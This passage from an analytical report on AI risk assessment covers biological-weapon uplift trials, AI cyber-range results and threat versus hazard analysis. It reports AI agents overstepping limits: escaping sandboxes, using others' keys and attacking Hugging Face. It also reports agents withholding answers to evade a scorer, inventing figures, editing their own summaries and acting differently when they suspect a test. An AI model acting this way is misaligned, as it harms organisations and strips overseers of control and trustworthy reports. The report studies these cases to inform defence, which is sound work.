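This null result doesn't rule out much. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

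Other measures suggest a small benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent grew the cells successfully, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the team estimated the improvement on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

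The trial provided a laboratory and materials, which an amateur would have to find. But the models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

### Anthropic's judgements on weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type of such weapon.

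In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it said it is difficult to be sure whether a model meets the definition. The classification is a precaution, so it does not contradict the null result with beginners. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up a team of experts and improve their chances of success.

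The strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities came from an exercise in protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

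If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without it would take both top places one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's suggestion that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to rule out a modest advantage. Every team used the model, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists for Mythos 5.1, which it released in September. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. In separate tests, biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time, and one chemistry expert gave it 0. Testers found that it made over-optimistic plans, guessed at quantities and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic again decided the model had not reached CB-2.

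The company that sells the models sets these thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can reword them. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' third-party tracker of company policies, CB-2 used to be about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It is now about replacing world-leading specialists. That looks harder to meet, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

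An outside review published by MCNAIR found that the Mythos 5.1 decision depended mostly on tests with human participants. Such tests are more realistic than automated ones, but they are small and hard to repeat. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2, like Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2, but wants the company to explain what score would have changed the decision.

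Some people have apparently tried to use the models for this purpose. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) adds that state-backed research groups were among them. This is again the company's account, and work that could support a weapon would still need much more development to produce one.

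### Money and reliance

Criminals already use AI to get money, and the JADEPUFFER agent demanded a ransom by itself. In theory, an AI agent with its own money could pay people to do what it can't, such as collecting a parcel, and they might never learn who had hired them.

An AI system that people rely on can cause harm without going beyond the access it was given. Anthropic sees a risk of catastrophe from systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue a goal while hiding what they are doing. Suppose an official asks an AI assistant to summarise 500 letters from the public. If the summary leaves out most of the letters on one side, the official probably won't notice, and no security alarm will go off, because the assistant had permission to read all the letters.

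For Mythos 5, Anthropic considered whether a model in general use could undermine decisions in major governments or research at other AI developers. It rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low, then raised the rating to low in September, citing incidents in hacking tests. Those incidents involved computers, so they are only indirect evidence that a model would mislead the people who depend on it.

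### Would securing computers be enough?

An AI model runs on computers and can't pick up a test tube, so it can cause the harms above only through a computer or a person. It might therefore seem that good computer security would prevent them.

But computer security mostly stops people and programs from doing things without permission, and sending somebody a persuasive message doesn't require a break-in. Perfectly secure computers would still have delivered the messages in the persuasion experiments, and they wouldn't have stopped Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

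Securing the computers that run the model does more good, because the company in charge of them can refuse dangerous requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. This works only while nobody steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities. Ordinary computer security therefore protects against some harm outside computing, but the filter has to classify requests by subject, which a firewall or a password does not do.

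The need for a person to act is also a limit. In the laboratory trial, 144 of the 153 beginners failed to complete the central tasks, even though half of them had models that would answer almost anything. But this limit is weaker when the person is already an expert, and it disappears when people don't realise they are helping, because passing on a false story or approving a fraudulent payment takes no special skill.

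### The least defended route

People who worry about generality also argue that a general system can choose whichever route is least defended. Suppose there are four ways to reach an aim, with chances of success of 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent. A system that can try only one will choose the 10 percent route, so completely securing the other three doesn't help the defender. If it can try all four, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90), or about 17 percent.

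This is realistic when the aim is to get a password, since an attacker can exploit a flaw, find the password exposed online or trick the help desk. It is less realistic when there are few ways to achieve the aim. Anyone who wants a biological weapon needs somebody to make it in a laboratory, however good the system is at hacking or persuasion.

The system also has to recognise the weakest point. OpenAI's agents failed to do this when they attacked Hugging Face instead of handing in their flags. Testers found that Mythos 5.1 had poor strategic judgement and tended to settle on the same design however they phrased the request.

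A system's ability also varies from route to route. In the tests, systems were strongly persuasive in text, gave beginners no clear benefit in the laboratory, and gave experts a benefit that is hard to measure. A system must also be inclined to leave the route it was given, and training seems to affect this. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than earlier models did, so it may behave worse in ordinary use than these figures suggest.

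A system that can choose among several routes to a goal benefits least from that choice when all the routes pass through the same place. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen every order, whether a person or a model designed it. The screening may not catch everything. In a test of whether models can get past it, Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten disease-causing agents, though Anthropic doubts that success in this test means the designs would work.

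## Is the difference one of kind or only of degree?

Unlike a computer virus, an AI agent can learn, pursue goals and perform a wide range of tasks. Security specialists still disagree about whether AI is a new kind of threat or a stronger version of a familiar one, partly because they rarely define "kind".

For planning purposes, a difference between threats is one of kind if it changes which questions a risk assessment must answer or which defences can work, and one of degree if it only changes the numbers in the assessment. Suppose a shop loses twice as much to shoplifters as it did last year. The owner still needs to know how often people steal and how much they take, and a better camera by the door still helps. If the thief is the cashier, the owner needs to know who can open the till, and the camera by the door is no use.

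A large enough change of degree can also stop a defence from working. A guard who walks round the shop every hour may catch a thief who needs two hours to open the safe, but probably not one who needs ten minutes.

### A virus, a hacker and an agent compared

| | Virus or worm | Human hacker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | None; follows its author's rules | Learns from each job and remembers | Has skills from training and adapts in use, but starts afresh each time unless it has notes |
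| Goal-directedness | Stops at an obstacle its author did not foresee | Finds another way or gives up | Often finds another way, depending on the model and the program around it |
| Generality | Does only what its code sets out | Can do many kinds of task | Can do many kinds of task, some much better than others |
| Copying | Copies itself, often in under a second | Cannot copy himself; a recruit needs years of training | Anyone with the model and enough hardware can run identical copies |
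| Speed | Seconds or minutes per machine | Many hours to weeks for a company network | Hours or days for a company network, in tests |
| Cost of an extra copy | Almost nothing | Another salary | The computing, which is free to an attacker who steals it |
| Fear of punishment | None, though its author may have some | Usually some, but less if a state protects him | None that anyone has shown, though its operator may have some |

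Human hackers already learn, get around obstacles and do many kinds of task, so these abilities separate AI agents from malware but not from people. To prepare for an agent, a defender who has planned only for viruses needs to ask more than which flaw the program uses and whether the machines have the patch, while one who has planned for human intruders already assumes that they will try something else if the first attempt fails.

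But nobody can copy a human hacker, and skilled ones are scarce. Just Security's article *When AI Runs the Operations* gives the example of Russia's war in Ukraine, where Russian cyberattacks became much cruder within weeks of the invasion because the attackers had used up the technical resources they started with.

A rough calculation shows how much copying could matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for AI models to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to take over one of them. Attacking 1,000 such networks would take one person about 11 working years, but 1,000 copies of a capable agent could attack them all at once. On a harder network, the median run by OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack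 AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 1,000 runs would cost roughly $168,000.

For most organisations this is a change of degree, because they should expect more skilled attempts than before. But a village school may have been safe mainly because no skilled attacker would spend 20 hours on it. If a skilled attack comes to take much less time, being an uninteresting target will no longer protect the school.

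Fear of punishment only partly distinguishes human hackers from AI agents. The law discourages many people from hacking, and nobody has shown that it discourages an AI agent. But it also does little to discourage hackers who work for a hostile state, and a criminal who uses an agent can still go to prison. Agents can also respond to the prospect of a penalty. OpenAI's agents, for example, held back their answers because they expected an automatic scorer to fail them.

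The clearest difference in kind is that the attacker may be the defender's own system, as when OpenAI's agents attacked its network on their way to Hugging Face. Organisations already plan for dishonest employees and faulty equipment, but neither plan fits this case. To guard against dishonest employees, they look for motives such as debt or a grudge. For faulty equipment, they consider what happens if a part fails, but not whether the part will then work around the safety switch. An organisation that runs AI agents has to consider what each agent can reach and what it tends to do when it can't finish its task.

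### The case for continuity

The best-known statement of the continuity view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had large effects, but only as fast as people and organisations could change how they worked. They expect people to stay in control of AI by methods engineers already use, such as limiting a system's permissions and monitoring it.

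Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most protection against misuse has to come from outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, so a mail filter is a better place to stop the fraud. They also point out that automated tools for finding vulnerabilities have tended to help defenders more than attackers.

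Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", later made clear that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Both groups agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they disagreed about how likely that was.

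The argument from slow adoption applies better to hospitals and banks than to criminals. A hospital has to train staff and satisfy regulators before it uses a new system, while a criminal can try one immediately. Slow adoption may even make matters worse for a while, if attackers take up new tools faster than defenders repair old machines.

Recent attacks also provide evidence of continuity. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but expects it to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks. In November the centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, it found that the weaknesses involved were not new and that the AI tools gave attackers no abilities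 that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The centre also found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Attackers exploited a public website or similar application, sent fraudulent messages, misused a real user's account, or exploited a remote-access service.

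This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the categories are broad. If an AI invented a completely new way to break into a website, the incident would still count as an attack on a public application. The year also ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

OpenAI drew a partly similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident, though either side can cite its report. OpenAI concluded that collectives of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that basic measures such as strong authentication and dividing up a network are as important as ever. But it also found that such collectives make attackers considerably more capable, and it warned organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

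In its plans for its own agents, OpenAI promised to strengthen its network and incident response, as it might have done after any break-in. It also promised to change how it trains its models and to monitor the notes they write while working. These last two measures are a new kind of defence, because a company can't retrain a human intruder or read his thoughts.

### The case for discontinuity

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He published the essay in 2023. His argument has four main steps:

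1. Human brains are biological machines, so people could in principle build a machine with the same level of intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because it could read much faster and its copies could pool their experience.
3. A system that pursues a goal will form subgoals of its own, such as control over its surroundings.
4. Unless its goals firmly include human well-being, it could do enormous harm in pursuit of something else.

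An AI could cause harm that nobody intended. One of Bengio's examples is a military AI that is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer systems and might come to treat the people on the other side as obstacles. If he is right, such a system would differ in kind from both malware and human hackers. Defenders would have to ask whether anybody could still stop it, and catching the person who started it might not help.

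The argument shows only that this could happen. Bengio accepts the point but replies that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough. He also thinks a slight mismatch between its goals and people's could do more damage if the system were much more powerful than people.

Some of what he describes has since happened. He wrote that language models had little or no ability to act on their own, which is no longer true of the agents built from them. The Hugging Face agents formed subgoals that nobody had given them. Copies also pool experience in a limited way when developers train a model on the results of many runs. But these agents are still far from the system in his argument, which would be more intelligent than people in every domain.

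Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describe something closer to present technology, which they call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent. It would carry out by itself the kind of operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Just Security gives the example of the breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside government networks copying the security clearance files of millions of people.

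To keep going without human help, such an agent would have to do five things. Parts of each have already happened:

1. **Set up and run its own computers.** The Toronto worm installed its own model on new machines in a laboratory.
2. **Coordinate many copies.** OpenAI's agents did this through their message boards.
3. **Obtain computing power and money.** Agents have used stolen passwords, and one demanded a ransom, but nobody has reported an agent that paid its own running costs.
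4. **Avoid detection and shutdown.** OpenAI's agents got round its repairs within a day. They did not survive once staff understood what was happening and shut down the models.
5. **Adapt and improve.** Agents have corrected and rewritten their own code, but nobody has reported one that escaped its developer and then retrained its model.

Most of the danger the researchers describe comes from people who would use these agents as tools. A mid-level criminal gang, for example, might gain skills that only the best hackers at the US National Security Agency have today. For the gang's victims, that would be a very large change of degree.

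The researchers treat loss of control as a separate and less likely risk, in which the agent becomes an attacker that nobody meant to create. They point out that an agent built to defeat other people's defences would also be well equipped to resist being switched off. This seems right, but whether the agent would try to resist depends on its training and instructions.

### How far can AI run a whole attack?

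The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel chaired by Bengio published in February, was cautious about this. By then, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out an entire cyberattack in the real world. AI systems could not reliably complete long attacks. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors.

Long attacks are difficult because small failure rates multiply. If an attack has 32 steps and each works 95 percent of the time, the whole attack works only 0.95^32, or 19 percent, of the time. AISI's simulated network called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first look around to full control. Since April, AI models have completed it and two other networks:

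| AISI's report | Simulated network | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
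| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The rise from three completed runs to six could be luck. With ten attempts each, two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But other evidence suggests that the newer version had improved. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it also completed Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial control systems and that no model had solved before.

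If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had only one try at each, it would need to succeed at each step about 96 percent of the time to complete 30 percent of runs, and about 98 percent of the time to complete 60 percent. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden new ability.

Both of those networks were easy targets because they had no defenders and the models started with access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for attackers. The models had no login, and their only instruction was to get administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. Help Net Security reports that the models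 formed hypotheses about the services they found, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools.

AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

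A wrongly configured router made the test easier. It let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they never had to break through its outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that this amounted to starting as an intruder already inside.

Help Net Security lists further limits. The machines had automatic protection, but no security staff were watching for intruders. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The result is strong evidence that these models can take over a well-secured small network from the inside if nobody is watching, but it isn't evidence that they can get in from outside or hide from people looking for them.

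Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, had models attack real software and hardware in which it had planted no flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. The model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

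A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if, among other possibilities, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and in September it classed the model as Critical.

February's judgement about the real world is also out of date. In the JADEPUFFER attack and at Hugging Face, agents went from first gaining access to controlling other machines without a person directing each move. It is hard to say how common such attacks have become. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That comparison includes attacks in which AI gave only some help, and organisations may also have become more willing to report them.

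Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suffered one of the attacks that month. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but IBTimes UK notes that the government has not identified the tools or methods. Without those details, it is unclear whether an AI ran the attack or only helped someone who could have done it without AI.

In the NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, presents the Zero Energy result as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risks. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also wrote that the tools needed for protection already exist and that the urgency is what is new. By the definition used here, he is describing a large difference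 of degree.

The pace of improvement may make that difference much larger. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. The newer rate would increase the length almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. The longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, so it is hard to predict from this trend when an agent could run a campaign lasting months.

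### What would favour each side?

So far, AI used by an attacker differs from a skilled human hacker mostly in degree. An organisation's own AI agents differ in kind, because they can work around controls without an attacker directing them. New evidence could change either conclusion, but another record score or a larger number of attacks would not, because people on both sides of the question expect those.

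Tests with alert defenders would be more useful. AISI has said it wants to add active monitoring and real-time response to its networks. If trained staff stop AI agents about as often as they stop skilled people, that would support a difference of degree. If agents regularly succeed because they attack in too many places at once for the staff to respond, that would support a difference of kind, even if each technique is familiar.

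Another test is whether an attack outlasts the people behind it. If the difference is only one of degree, the attack should end soon after the police arrest them or an AI company closes their accounts. An agent that carried on for months, paying for its own computers and replacing the ones it lost, would be strong evidence against that view.

The best evidence about an organisation's own agents will come from ordinary use with the normal safeguards switched on. If agents with narrow permissions almost never go beyond their tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that familiar engineering controls are enough. If break-ins continue under those conditions, and investigators can find nobody who ordered them or stood to gain, Bengio's concern will be much harder to dismiss.

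## How does confusing them distort a risk assessment?

A risk assessment lists what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how harmful each item would be. An assessor who thinks of AI as a form of hacking will list the ways an attacker could use or break into an AI system, but may leave out harm the system could do without an attacker. An assessor who blames the machine for every incident involving AI will overlook the attackers. The list also depends on the assessor's field, because security specialists and safety engineers use different methods.

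### Threat modelling

Security specialists use threat modelling to work out who might attack a system and how. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) divides a security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to steal or damage it, and a vulnerability the adversary can use.

Suppose a furniture shop wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails and pay refunds of up to $200. Its threat model might go like this:

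1. Describe the system. The agent reads incoming email, looks up orders and can send money.
2. List the assets, here the customers' addresses and the refund account.
3. List the adversaries, such as fraudsters, data thieves and a resentful employee.
4. Look for a way in for each of them. A fraudster could hide instructions to the agent in an email.
5. Rank the attacks and choose defences. A member of staff might approve any refund to a new bank account.

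AI developers use a version of this to decide what to test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official deciding whether to allow an AI system's release. The official worries about software developers at power stations and similar sites who might turn against their employer but have no training in hacking. These developers can already program and know the site, so the official doesn't need to test whether the AI could teach them that. However, they don't know how to move from one machine to another inside the network. The official therefore sets the danger threshold at the AI producing code that can do this without being detected by standard security software.

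Each step makes the test narrower and easier to run. But the example assumes a person who intends harm, so a system could stay below the danger level and still cause damage on its own.

### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers start from the harm and work back to anything that could cause it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adapts a US military safety standard to AI. Her method has five main steps:

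1. State where the system will run and what for. A driverless car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow.
2. List the hazards, including those that arise when the system does exactly what its designers wanted.
3. Rate the severity of each hazard on a four-step scale and its likelihood on a five-step scale, then combine the two ratings.
4. Choose measures that would make the hazard rarer or less harmful, and turn them into requirements.
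5. Rate the hazards again, and repeat until the remaining risk is tolerable.

In one of Khlaaf's examples, a calculation error sets a driverless car's speed limit to a value that isn't a number. The car then accelerates out of control, although nobody has attacked it.

She also distinguishes between a system's purpose and what it must not do. A driverless car has to get into the correct lane for a turn, but a separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. A car that always reached the correct lane could still cause accidents by violating this requirement.

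At the furniture shop, a hazard analysis might start with one customer receiving another's address. The agent could cause this by confusing two customers with the same name. The analyst would not have found that possibility by considering the adversaries in the threat model.

### Khlaaf's objection to threat modelling

Khlaaf argues that threat modelling should not be the main method for measuring the harm an AI system causes. Threat modelling is a security method, meant to protect a system from its surroundings, whereas safety means protecting the surroundings from the system. Vulnerability scores have the same limit because they rate flaws that an attacker could exploit. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police exploited no such flaw, so these scores would not have covered it.

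Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about the term "red teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation's staff will detect it and respond. AI companies often use the term to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model. A company can do a lot of that testing without learning whether its staff would notice an intrusion. OpenAI staff traced an alarm to the hacking test in June and let the run continue.

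Khlaaf's paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2026, but its front page is dated 7 March 2023 and names the security firm Trail of Bits. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cited it two years before the posting. Khlaaf's examples include GPT-3 and Bard, an early Google chatbot, so she was not writing about agents that break into other companies.

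Those agents did harm without an attacker, which supports her main point, but they also expose a weakness in ordinary hazard analysis. As Qi and colleagues explain, safety engineers usually estimate how often a failure happens by chance, while security specialists assume the worst case. A fault that would occur by chance one time in a million may occur every time if an attacker can trigger it.

An AI agent can fall between these two cases. The Hugging Face agents mostly looked for extra access when they could not finish their tasks, so a failure rate measured on easy tasks may be far too low for hard ones. One remedy is for the company to list its own agent as an adversary, without assuming it is malicious.

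Khlaaf counts a threat as a possible type of hazard, so a hazard analysis can include a threat model, as long as the analyst starts with the harm and then considers attackers among its possible causes. That order seems right, but the method still needs a likelihood for every hazard. Khlaaf concedes that nobody has worked out how to estimate these likelihoods for AI, because developers decide only how a model learns, not what it learns.

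### An outage with no attacker

Conventional software can also cause enormous losses without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The update made Falcon on Windows machines check 21 pieces of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing one, it read memory outside the permitted area and Windows crashed. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows and starts early, so many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

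CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft, roughly 40 times as many as WannaCry infected. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time by deleting a file. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Like the worldwide estimates for WannaCry, this figure came from a model.

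An airline's threat model would probably have listed Falcon as a defence. An analyst looking for hazards would instead have considered what happens if any program with such deep access fails, whoever made it. The outage happened because Falcon followed faulty instructions, so it was not an AI incident. It still shows that the expected loss can be above zero even when there is no attacker.

### A worked example with invented figures

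Suppose a company expects four serious attacks a year. Each has a 5 percent chance of success, and a successful one costs $2 million. The expected yearly loss is

4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $0.4 million

If there are no attackers, the first number is zero and so is the answer.

Now suppose the company also runs AI agents, which carry out 100,000 tasks a year. In one run out of 10,000 an agent oversteps its instructions, and in 5 percent of those cases the harm reaches an outsider, again at a cost of $2 million. The expected loss from the agents is

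100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × $2 million = $1 million

| Source of loss | Expected events a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 0.2 | $0.4 million |
| The company's own agents | 0.5 | $1 million |
| Total | 0.7 | $1.4 million |

An assessor who counted only attackers would miss more than two-thirds of the total and could easily spend money on the wrong safeguards. Halving the attackers' chance of success saves $0.2 million a year, while halving the chance that an agent's mistake reaches an outsider saves $0.5 million. Catching more criminals might reduce the number of attacks, but it would not reduce the harm from agents' mistakes.

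The company must also avoid counting the same loss twice. If a fraudster uses hidden instructions to take over an AI agent, the company should count the loss as an attack. A loss counts as an agent failure only if the agent overstepped its limits without outside interference.

The result depends heavily on the invented rate of one in 10,000. At one in 25,000, the agents would cost the company the same as the attackers, and at one in a million they would hardly matter. Testing can't easily establish the true rate. If it is one in 10,000, a company that watches 1,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The company would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence, and even then only for tasks like those it tested.

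Published incidents don't show how often misalignment occurs either. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that had to find earnings figures. The model searched for other people's exposed access keys, used them without permission and, when it still could not get the figures, made them up. OpenAI also found 27 cases in which a model had edited the summaries it used to continue its work. These cases don't give a rate without the number of runs, and OpenAI warned against reading its reports as a measure of frequency.

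A company that runs agents can count their tasks and record the oversteps it finds. Until it has done so, a range reflects its uncertainty better than a single figure. If agents overstep in between one in a million and one in 10,000 tasks, the expected cost of oversteps is between $10,000 and $1 million a year.

### When failures are not independent

An average can also hide the possibility that everything will fail at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week. The expected number of failures is 10. If the copies fail independently, the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread around the average, is

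√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3

So most weeks will bring between 7 and 13 failures. The chance of more than 30 is less than one in a million.

If instead all the copies share one flaw, and there is a 1 percent chance that something will trigger it that week, the expected number of failures is still 10. But in 99 weeks out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other week all 1,000 agents fail. A company with enough staff to deal with 30 failures would be well prepared for the first situation and overwhelmed in the second.

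Most real systems are somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' failures, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always fail together, the standard deviation becomes

√(n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ])

where n is the number of copies and p is each copy's chance of failing. Even a small correlation makes a large difference:

| Correlation between copies | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
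|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

The assumption of independence works best for hardware. Engineers can measure how often a type of component wears out, and one part usually wears out independently of the next. Khlaaf warns against applying methods designed for such random failures to AI. Software failures are systematic, meaning the same conditions will produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. When CrowdStrike's update crashed a computer, replacing it with an identical one running the same update would not have helped.

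Copies of an AI model have the same weights, and therefore the same blind spots. They don't always fail together, because they receive different inputs and their output is partly random. But agents that can message each other may also spread a behaviour. After one agent shared Hugging Face passwords, about 700 joined the attack. An estimate that treated these as 700 independent decisions would have put the chance of so many joining at almost zero.

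The same error can make a safeguard look better than it is. If an agent errs in 1 percent of cases and a second system misses 1 percent of those errors, an uncaught error occurs in one case in 10,000. If the second system is a copy of the first and misses every error the first makes, the rate is one in 100, the same as with no second system. A different model should be a better reviewer, though models trained on similar data may share some mistakes.

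### What past losses leave out

A company could try to avoid these guesses by averaging what cyber incidents have cost in the past. The average is misleading when a few very large losses account for much of the total. Suppose, again with invented figures, that losses range from $1 million to $10 billion and that incidents become ten times rarer each time the size of the loss goes up tenfold:

| Size of loss | Share of incidents | Share of the total loss |
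|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 90% | 25% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 9% | 25% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.9% | 25% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.09% | 25% |

The largest incidents are a thousand times rarer than the smallest but cost a thousand times as much on average, so the two groups contribute equally to total losses. A record of 100 incidents would have a 91 percent chance of containing none of the largest, and anyone using it would probably underestimate the average loss. A record of computer worms through 2016 would have included neither WannaCry nor NotPetya.

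The causes of loss have also changed, which makes the past record a weaker guide. Most past losses came from human attackers, conventional malware and ordinary faults, while AI agents able to break into a company are recent. Forty years without a given type of disaster would be fair evidence about the next year if nothing important had changed. Even then, a disaster with a 7 percent chance of happening each year would be absent for 40 years about one time in 20.

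However, a short record doesn't show that a disaster is likely. One would also expect forty years without a disaster if the yearly chance were one in a million. The record can rule out the highest estimates, but an assessor needs other evidence to choose among the rest, such as tests of what the systems can do and an account of how the disaster would happen.

### The opposite mistake

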